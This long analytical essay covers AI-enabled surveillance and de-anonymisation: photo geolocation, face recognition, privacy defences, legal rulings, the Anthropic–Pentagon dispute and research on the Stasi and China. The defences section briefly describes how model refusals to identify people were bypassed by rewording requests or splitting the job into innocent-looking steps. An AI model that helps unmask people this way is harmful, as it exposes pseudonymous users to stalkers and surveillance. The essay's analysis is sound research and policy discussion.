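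People rarely post only one photograph. If an AI had an independent one-in-four chance of locating each picture to within a kilometre, it would have a 76 per cent chance of locating at least one of five pictures taken near someone's home. The true figure is probably lower because pictures of the same street share many clues, and a stalker would still have to work out which of the AI's guesses was right.

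*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in many tests of how well AI can tell where a photograph was taken. In four of the five collections it checked, 56 to 98 per cent of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialised systems learn from or search. A system could therefore get the place right by recognising the photographer's camera or habits. On one set of Flickr photographs, the best specialised system placed 33 per cent within a kilometre, but only 12 per cent after the researchers removed the photographers' other pictures from its database. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model that does not use the database, stayed at 24 per cent. Earlier rankings therefore understated the danger from general models, which are also the easiest for a stalker to use.

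The flaw may itself threaten privacy. If software can recognise a photographer, it might connect a pseudonymous photo account to a named one, though Jiang and colleagues did not try this.

How well AI models can work out where a photo was taken still varies a great deal from picture to picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61 per cent accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that when the investigative group Bellingcat gave GPT-5 Pro five of its hardest pictures in 2025, the model did no better than an older, cheaper one from OpenAI.

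### Faces

A face is harder to hide than a detail in a post, such as an employer's name. In *FACE RECOGNITION*, prepared for a talk in June, Patrick Grother (2026), who tests face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described adding his own 2004 portrait to a collection of portraits of 12 million other people. Current software ranked him as the top match even when it searched with a side-on photograph from 2014.

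Grother says that a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the collection, their picture there is not too old, and the image is untampered with and of reasonable quality. He adds caveats about twins and covered faces. Very poor images, ageing, injury and children's faces still cause errors. A 2019 NIST report had already found that the best software missed about 0.1 per cent of people when it searched 12 million with good portraits. But in at least 5 per cent of images, the right match scored so weakly that a human had to decide.

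Face recognition software can also make mistakes when images are bad. Grother shows that it may give a high similarity score to two different people when one picture is tiny, as a face in security footage often is. The rate of false matches varies between groups. Among men aged 20 to 35, one program wrongly matched two people born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

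If the person in the footage is not in the collection, the best match is always someone else. The larger the collection, the more that person is likely to resemble the culprit. Argueta and Bowyer (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, drew the "suspect" in a photo line-up from collections of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 pictures. With larger collections, witnesses were more likely to pick the wrong person and more confident when they did. Facial recognition searches have contributed to several wrongful arrests in the United States.

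*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate whether the person in a face search is really in the collection, using the ranks of the top match's other pictures in the same search. This check could spare innocent people from arrest if police used it, but it would not protect someone whom the software correctly identified at a protest or a clinic. Members of the public can also search for faces on sites such as PimEyes, so the technology threatens people's privacy from each other as well as from institutions.

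### What defences achieve

Wen and Li tried six defences on 143 of their invented interviews, choosing only interviews that at least one AI model had already solved. The table gives the average for 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Defence | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Paraphrase only the phrases most likely to identify the speaker | 48.4% |
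| Delete those phrases | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Tell the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The averages overstate how well these defences work, because an attacker can try several models. After Wen and Li had masked the names, 85 per cent of the speakers were still identified by at least one model. False details prevented every model from identifying the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. In some of the others, models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

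Telling a model not to identify people had the largest effect, but this instruction is more useful against accidental identification than against a stalker, who would leave it out. In Ko and colleagues' harmless tasks, a similar instruction cut Claude 4.5's identification rate from 77 to 7 per cent, while its score for completing the work fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. However, in 37 per cent of the cases where Wen and Li's models withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in their searches, so anyone with access to the search records could find it.

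A reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggested asking an AI to rewrite one's posts, which changes the style but keeps the facts. This may help against systems like Zhang and Zhang's, but it should do much less against the one that Lermen and colleagues built, which relies mainly on what people say. Inventing a different city and job would work better, but it would mislead everyone else in the conversation. Posting less under each name probably helps too, since the film fans were much easier to find once they had discussed ten films. But someone who changes names often cannot build up a reputation or keep many friends.

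Photographs are easier to disguise. Shi and colleagues wrote software that alters a few small details so that a picture seems to come from somewhere else with a similar landscape. The share of pictures that Gemini 3 Flash located to within a kilometre fell from 26 to 4 per cent, though the pictures looked much the same. Attackers who asked for several possible locations recovered some of the lost accuracy.

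Websites could make large searches harder by limiting how much user data anyone can download and by detecting programs that copy it automatically. Lermen and colleagues think this is the most effective short-term measure. It should hinder someone who wants to compare a whole forum with a whole professional network, but it offers less protection from an ex-partner who only wants to read one account, as any visitor can. It also does not affect copies that already exist, and the researchers themselves took Reddit comments from archives that anyone could download. Methods for computing on hidden data do not help, because people publish these posts for others to read.

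AI companies could make their models refuse to help identify people. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, some models did refuse at first, but small changes to the wording of the request got round this. An attacker can also split the job into summarising, comparing and ranking, which all look innocent. No company monitors the models that people run on their own computers.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

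These experiments are strong evidence that privacy is eroding, since a cheap search now often succeeds when the target has written a lot. They also support the claim that privacy is becoming hard to keep, at least for people with distinctive jobs or years of posts under one name. To stay hidden, such people may have to write less, keep changing names or lie about themselves.

Most of the film fans and most of the people in Anthropic's interviews remained unidentified, so the experiments do not show that privacy has become impossible. Lermen and colleagues' verdict on pseudonyms is sensible advice for a whistleblower with a long posting history, but too strong for someone who occasionally discusses films. That may soon change, because old posts will still be available to later models. On the 143 interviews, a small model from April 2025 identified 42 per cent of the speakers, and a larger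 one from July 2026 identified 95 per cent.

A better test would use people who really are anonymous. Researchers could invite a random sample of a forum's pseudonymous users to take part. Those who agreed would give their real names to an independent body, which would reveal them only after the AI system had made its guesses. The most secretive users would probably decline, but their posts are public, so researchers could at least check whether they wrote less, or more guardedly, than those who agreed.

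The researchers could also use the same volunteers to measure how often the system names the wrong person. If they removed a volunteer's profile from the collection and ran the search again, any name the system produced would be wrong. About 30,000 such searches without an error would show that the system wrongly names fewer than one person in 10,000. Some volunteers could also rewrite their posts or add false details before the search. If the system still found most of them, even careful people would find it hard to keep their privacy. If it found only a few, mainly those who had written the most, ordinary caution would still protect most people who post under another name.

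## How far AI surveillance has spread and what has restrained it

Police and immigration officers already use AI every day to track cars and recognise faces. There is much less public evidence that any government uses language models to read a whole population's messages, although several governments have the data and software to try.

### What is in use in late 2026

Flock Safety runs the best-known network of number-plate readers in the United States. Its cameras photograph every passing car, and its software reads the plate and notes features such as colour and bumper stickers, so police can look for a car without knowing its number. In 2025 the company said that more than 5,000 communities used its cameras, which scanned over 20 billion vehicles a month. That is about two scans a day for every vehicle registered in the country. Many customers share their records, so police can search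 far beyond their own town. In May 2025, according to the news site 404 Media, a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

American immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to compare strangers' faces with government photographs. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. In 2025, the immigration agency ICE also agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps to choose people for deportation. The contract is not evidence that the system works well.

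London's Metropolitan Police publishes unusually detailed figures on live face recognition. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and compared them with lists of wanted people. The software raised about 2,000 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false, and officers made 962 arrests. A police force can keep false alarms manageable by looking for a limited list of people and ignoring weak matches. But the cameras scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest. In January 2026, the British government announced that it would increase the number of face-recognition vans from 10 to 50.

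The clearest evidence that software has chosen people to detain in China comes from government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. In one week of June 2017, a police data platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to indoctrination camps. Outsiders estimate that China now has several hundred million surveillance cameras, but they don't know how many are linked to facial recognition software. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently connected to Chinese state bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. These requests are weaker evidence than the Xinjiang documents because they show only what the users wanted to build.

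The public knows least about how intelligence agencies use AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks. The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said in 2024 that their staff used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. The British government has also promised £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. Privacy International infers from such evidence that agencies probably use AI to analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships and predict their movements. That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody outside the agencies can say how many people such analysis affects.

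Privacy International also cites press reports of a programme called "Catch and Revoke", in which American officials used AI in early 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts. If the reports are right, the government has already used software to help decide which students should lose their visas because of their opinions, which is much closer to the fears about tyranny than using cameras to find stolen cars.

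### The Chatrie ruling

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police learned little from witnesses and security footage except that he had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached. They got a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to hand over location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google first sent the records without names. The police then asked for two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally for three users' identities. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area straight afterwards.

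The government argued that Chatrie had given up his right to object by letting Google record where he went. It relied on the *third-party doctrine*, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. Under the doctrine, people who give information to a company can't reasonably expect it to stay private, so the police can obtain it without a warrant. The doctrine mattered less when companies knew little about their customers. Applied strictly today, it would remove constitutional protection from much of what people keep on their phones.

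The U.S. Supreme Court had already made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone companies' records of which masts a phone had used. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, it extended that exception to Google's location records. These were far more precise, placing a phone within about 20 metres rather than somewhere in an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, and they did so an average of 720 times a day rather than 101. The majority also rejected the idea that users had freely chosen to share their movements, because Google had repeatedly prompted them to turn on location tracking and often warned that their devices would not work correctly without it.

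The government also argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The majority replied that even a short record can reveal someone's politics, religion or sex life. It added that the police could pick any two hours from a database that covered everything.

The decision leaves a lot open. Obtaining the data is now a search, but a valid warrant makes a search lawful, and the police in this case had a warrant. A lower court thought the warrant was plainly invalid because it covered so many people, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The Supreme Court declined to review this good-faith exception, which could allow prosecutors to keep using evidence from improper searches that officers believed were legal.

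Google had also made this method largely obsolete. In December 2023 it announced that it would move users' location histories from its own servers to their phones, which would leave it with nothing to hand over. This design change protected people from geofence warrants to Google sooner than the Court did, but it didn't protect them from the many other companies that collect locations.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise be needed for

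A weather or prayer app may ask for a user's location and pass it to a data broker, a company that combines such records and sells them to buyers that include government agencies. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that these agencies read *Carpenter* as limiting only what the government can force a company to disclose, not what a company sells willingly. *Chatrie* also concerned data that the police had demanded. An agency that takes this view can buy the same kind of location records without the work of getting a warrant for each person it watches.

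The US military's known purchases of commercial data are large. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon admits buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much, and it does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

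Language models make the data more useful because they can read reports and posts as well as tables. According to Just Security, an analyst could even start from an opinion and ask the model who in the database probably holds it. Just Security gives no example of the Pentagon doing this, but it notes that during the Vietnam War the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The military would now need far fewer people for such monitoring.

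In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have closed the loophole by stopping federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and a similar bill is still pending. Under a 2024 policy, each intelligence agency decides for itself whether a dataset is sensitive. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous administration's rules on AI and national security with a memorandum that tells agencies to respect civil liberties but does not explain how.

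### A surveillance law that lapsed without stopping surveillance

Congress let one surveillance law expire this year. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies also collect the American's words and can later search for them without a warrant. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) puts the number of foreigners affected at hundreds of thousands a year. The government says over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme.

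The law lapsed on 12 June, but the collection continued. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the agencies may keep collecting until the current approval runs out. That will happen on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

Renewal failed partly because Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official with no obvious qualifications for the job, to run the national intelligence office temporarily. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees have since begun working to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that they want to attach it to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. *The restoration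 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress had not settled the question by 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants agencies to get a warrant before they search for Americans' messages, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

People who trust institutions to adapt can point out that Congress refused to renew a powerful programme when it distrusted the person in charge. But legislators have argued for more than a decade about whether to require a warrant, and the agencies have been able to search without one the whole time.

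### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let a government use its AI for surveillance. Anthropic tried this, and the resulting dispute is the best test so far of what refusing achieves.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. One example is the commercial data loophole, since a ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover data that the government may lawfully buy.

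The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to use a lawful military tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, says that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a supplier with different politics might refuse something the public wanted. It is less convincing where the law is out of date, because officials can then lawfully do things that voters never had a chance to consider.

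At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions or to label it a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or spying. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

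Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur, and that it now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also said the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company. Her ruling protects a company that refuses government demands from wider retaliation, but does not let it keep the contract or control what the government does next.

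A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain designation, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns. Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views.

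Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

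The Pentagon found other suppliers without waiting for the courts. In May it announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. But if the Pentagon's definition of that term excludes purchased data, the ban may cover little of what worried Anthropic.

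Even while Anthropic's ban was in force, it existed only in the contract, and the company could not check that the Pentagon obeyed it because it could not see how the military was using Claude. One supplier's refusal may delay or embarrass a government, but it restrains surveillance for long only if most other capable suppliers also refuse, or if a court or legislature adopts the same limit.

### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

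The European Union has set legal limits that apply to every supplier. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned companies and governments from building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans software that uses people's faces or other bodily data to guess their race, politics or sexual orientation. That ban would cover a product based on the study of dating-site photographs.

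Police may use live face recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use it for these purposes. A court or independent authority must also approve each use, though in an emergency the approval can come afterwards.

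The Act is much more permissive about searches of recorded footage. It treats these as "high-risk", so the police can carry them out if they meet extra conditions. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's institutions backed a delay to December 2027. The distinction between live and recorded footage gives demonstrators little protection, since the police can film a demonstration and identify people an hour later.

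In March 2025, shortly after the AI Act's ban on live face recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups said that this broke the Act. Whether it did depends partly on whether comparing photographs soon after an event counts as live recognition, so a government that wants to identify peaceful marchers could argue that the ban does not apply.

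The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain, which is outside the EU, has no equivalent law, and Privacy International finds that the British government tends to exempt the intelligence agencies when it regulates technology. European law therefore restrains companies and ordinary police forces more than it restrains the agencies whose work is hardest for outsiders to see.

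### Cities that switched their cameras off

Many American cities and counties have dropped Flock's surveillance cameras without waiting for Congress or the courts to act. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* reports that Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, has counted 214 that have done so since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. Opposition comes from across the political spectrum. Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, covered the cancellations for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, and the libertarian Cato Institute has published a warning that Flock's system can track dissenters.

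Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its Flock readers on 26 August and said it would not hire another company to replace them. This is good evidence that surveillance can be reversed even after a city has paid for it and the police have grown used to it, which we would not expect if surveillance worked like a ratchet.

Only a small share of Flock's customers have cancelled, about one in 25 if its figure of 5,000 communities is right. Even if 90 left every month and none joined, the rest would take more than four years to leave. Some cities will also switch to one of Flock's competitors, and people in a town without cameras still drive through towns that have them. Not every cancellation is a win for privacy, either. DeFlock The USA's *Why Flock Pulling Cameras From One County Raises Flags* (2026), from a site that campaigns against the cameras, suggests that one county's contract may have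 ended to protect other deals.

### How long the rules took

These cases give a rough idea of how long rules take to arrive.

| What raised the question | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Police track a suspect's car by GPS, 2005 | Supreme Court rules in *Jones*, 2012 | Over 6 years |
| Police obtain phone-mast records, 2011 | Supreme Court rules in *Carpenter*, 2018 | 7 years |
| Police obtain Google location records, 2019 | Supreme Court rules in *Chatrie*, 2026 | 7 years |
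| Snowden reveals bulk collection of American phone records, 2013 | Congress ends it, 2015 | 2 years |
| European Commission proposes the AI Act, 2021 | First bans apply, 2025 | Nearly 4 years |
| Countries agree to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, 2013 | They agree to start drafting rules, 2026 | 13 years |

The Supreme Court has taken about as long each time, because a case has to begin with a real investigation and then pass through the lower courts. Congress moved faster once it knew the NSA was collecting phone records, but the collection had gone on in secret for years before Snowden revealed it. For secret programmes, most of the delay may come before anyone outside can object.

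The UN talks are slowest because so many governments have to agree, including some that want the weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in November that experts have two years to write the rules, and that governments have not decided whether these will be legally binding. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI and hopes to secure agreement on it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20.

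If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, as METR's measurements suggest, it will grow 64-fold in the two years set aside for drafting. Negotiators would then probably finish by regulating systems very different from those they started with. METR mostly tests software tasks, so its figures don't imply that surveillance will become 64 times more powerful.

A rule that arrives late can still cover technology invented after it. In *Chatrie*, the justices could apply the reasoning in *Carpenter* to a newer kind of record, and lower courts can now do the same with location data from cars or watches. Delay does the most harm when each new technique needs its own law, or when an agency can switch to a method that the last ruling did not mention, such as buying the data.

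Refusals can be much quicker than court rulings or legislation. Amazon stopped selling face recognition to the police in June 2020, about two weeks after a policeman murdered George Floyd. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms within months, and a city council can cancel a contract at its next meeting. A company or council can act this fast because it needs nobody else's agreement, but its decision binds only itself. Rules from courts and legislatures reach many more organisations. In the best cases, a quick refusal holds off the harm, or at least draws attention to it, until a wider rule is ready.

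### How to tell whether a rule binds

A rule restrains an agency if the agency goes without information that it wanted and could otherwise have obtained. Court victories and new laws are poor evidence of this by themselves, because the agency may get the same information another way. After *Chatrie*, for example, police forces might make fewer demands for location data because they were buying more of it. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many people's locations each agency obtained, by all routes, before and after the ruling.

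Section 702 provides one of the few sets of figures of this kind. The FBI searched the collected messages for Americans' details about three million times in 2021, though one large hacking investigation inflated that total. It then changed its systems so that agents no longer searched this data by default, and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. By the government's count, searches fell to about 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. The fall after 2021 is steep even if that year was exceptional, which suggests that internal rules can change what a secretive agency does, at least when it has to publish a number each year and is worried about losing the programme. A warrant requirement would test this further, because a judge could refuse searches that the FBI wanted to make.

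Nobody publishes comparable figures for purchased data or for officials' questions to language models. To supply them, agencies would have to log each search and the reason for it, and let an outside inspector or judge read a random sample. The inspector could check whether "lawful use" had come to include looking for people by their opinions. A city that had cancelled its plate-reader contract could check whether its police were still getting the same records from a neighbouring force.

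The consequences of breaking the rules would also matter. Officials would have a reason to obey if courts threw out evidence from improper searches and colleagues who spied on a critic or a former partner lost their jobs. A rule would have little effect if inspectors kept finding violations and the only result was more training.

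## What surveillance does to societies and to rulers' hold on power

Weak rules matter more if surveillance does serious damage where the rules fail. East Germany offers some of the best evidence of this, because the Stasi left records of where it had spied most, and researchers could follow what happened to people from those areas over the two decades after it closed.

### What the Stasi left behind

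In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 unofficial informers, a little under one in a hundred East Germans. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Some counties had more than eight times as many active informers per head as others. Across the country as a whole, people from heavily watched counties trusted strangers slightly more than people from less watched counties did. But this comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble.

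*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made all the laws, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory, so neighbouring counties that were alike in most ways could have different numbers of informers. To exclude local reasons for recruiting, the paper uses only the part of the difference in informer numbers that was predictable from the rest of each district. It also checks that the more heavily watched counties had not differed from their neighbours in unemployment, voter turnout or religion before the war.

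They then looked at surveys of people who had lived in these counties in 1989. For every 14 extra informers per 10,000 residents (one standard deviation), trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower, and people were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. They also earned about €84 a month less, or 5.6 per cent, roughly the same drop in pay as from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people. If the effect were the same at every level, removing them all would have raised incomes by about €230 a month, but this is a guess, because no county had fewer than 12 per 10,000.

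Interest in politics was already lower in these places just after reunification, but the income loss appeared only in the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues think distrust came first and later held people back in a market economy, partly because they got less education. The authorities also kept suspected dissidents out of university, which may have caused some of the loss more directly.

The effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime, and some had begun to fade by the late 2000s. The harm from surveillance therefore outlasted the regime by many years, but it seems to fade with time, so it falls short of civilisational harm.

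It is uncertain whether AI would do the same kind of damage. East Germans had reason to distrust each other because any friend might be an informer, whereas a camera gives nobody a reason to suspect their friends. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, suggests that modern dictators prefer digital surveillance partly because mass informing hurts trust and economic growth. But AI could also, in effect, turn friends into unwitting informers, for example if a friend's phone assistant reads the group chat and the government can get its records.

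### What people stop reading and saying

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used Snowden's revelations of June 2013 as a natural experiment. He counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles were legal to read and covered subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

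Average monthly views fell by 19.5 per cent after June 2013, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Views had been rising before then, and Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts Penney's main estimate at a drop of nearly 30 per cent. The drop was larger still for the topics volunteers had rated most sensitive. An earlier study of Google searches found a smaller effect, a 5 per cent fall in searches for sensitive terms, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017).

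Any before-and-after comparison is limited because other things change too. Techdirt notes that Wikipedia's traffic may have been falling in general. Strategic Study India (2016) describes Penney's partial answer, which is that traffic to 25 articles on less provocative security topics, such as "border patrol", dipped only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the revelations, may also have temporarily drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, which would make the later fall look bigger. Page views also can't show who stopped reading, or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

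Penney had expected readers to return once they realised that nobody was coming after them, but views kept falling for about a year. Research on China suggests that people may eventually get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, because they police themselves and each other, but that the effect weakens as they learn how much they can get away with. Their *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (2025), which uses two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, proposes that acceptance depends on what people think the state intends as well as how intrusive the technology is.

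Surveillance also can't frighten people unless they know about it. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that authoritarian governments conceal much of their digital control, and that propaganda makes it seem normal. Governments have a reason to hide their surveillance methods when they want to catch opponents, and to publicise them when they want to silence opponents.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to speak out against the chance and severity of punishment. If surveillance is perfect, whether someone defies the authorities or falls silent depends on how bold they are and no longer on how strongly they disagree. The model predicts that Russia's newest internet controls, which allow deeper surveillance than China's, will cause more self-censorship, other things being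 equal. Researchers still need to test this prediction, because the model alone is not evidence that it is true.

Some of the fear is well founded. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had petitioned to remove him from office, and circulated the list throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program. The government did not need AI to identify these voters because they had signed their names. Xu cites research which found that people on the list later earned 5 per cent less and became 1.3 percentage points less likely to have a job.

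None of these studies isolates the effect of AI. Researchers could do that by telling randomly assigned groups of online forum members that a person, a keyword filter, a language model or nobody would read their posts, then comparing what each group wrote about politics. If people held back as much for the language model as for the human reader, whether software really "reads" anything would hardly matter to its effect on political speech.

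### More arrests and fewer protests in China

People often confuse three claims about surveillance: that it prevents some protests, that it keeps regimes in power for longer, and that it can keep them there permanently. The most careful studies come from China and are about arrests and protests, so they provide little evidence about how long a regime will last.

Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a police system that began with databases of residents, identity checks in hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. If someone on a watch list books a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerts police in that person's home area, who stop them. The authorities later added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves in 2008, 2010 and 2012, so Xu could compare changes in political detentions there with changes elsewhere over the same years. Before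 the largest wave, detentions had followed almost the same trend in both groups.

After the cameras arrived, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average county detained only 0.13, so Xu concludes that the number almost doubled. Across all the pilot counties, this is roughly 60 more people a year in a country of well over a billion. The true number is probably higher, because the data include only prisoners whom human rights groups identified. Still, the small increase is consistent with Xu's theory that better information lets a ruler pick out a few determined opponents.

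The theory also predicts that such a ruler will spend less on keeping everyone else content. Xu found some support for this in the project's first phase. Counties that finished it early increased their spending on police and courts by about 4 to 12 per cent more than other counties, while their welfare spending grew more slowly. If this is right, surveillance harms people who have no interest in politics, because the government no longer needs to buy their goodwill.

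By 2017 the difference in detentions between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean the system had succeeded, or people may have learned to hide, which would mean it was losing its power. Xu's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Counts of prisoners also miss quieter kinds of repression. The Stasi, for example, often preferred to spread rumours about its targets and block their careers rather than arrest them.

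For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for police purchases of face-recognition software. Police forces bought more of it in the months after local unrest. The places with the most software will therefore tend to be those with the most unrest, so simply comparing places can't show how the software affects unrest.

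The researchers therefore used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder, rain and visibility, affects whether unrest also breaks out in a particular city. Today's weather can't have influenced how much face-recognition software the police bought last year. So the researchers could test whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in cities whose police already owned more of the software.

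An increase of one standard deviation in software reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Software and extra cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result is not simply due to richer or better-run cities having both more technology and less unrest.

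The reduction of a quarter applies only to the extra incidents that occur when the weather is right. Suppose the right weather raises the number of incidents in an average city from 10 to 14. With one standard deviation more software, the number would rise only to 13. The software would prevent one of the four extra incidents, which is about 7 per cent of the total. The true reduction in the weather's effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

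Random weather doesn't make the software purchases random. Police forces that bought a lot of software may also have cracked down in ways the researchers could not measure, although accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result. Some unrest may also have gone unreported, particularly if witnesses had become afraid to talk.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces that bought the software later hired fewer people, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a state that needs fewer people to enforce its will. Companies that won police contracts after unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest in one country can therefore help pay for surveillance technology that other governments buy. But the researchers stress that they don't think AI is the main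 reason for China's political stability.

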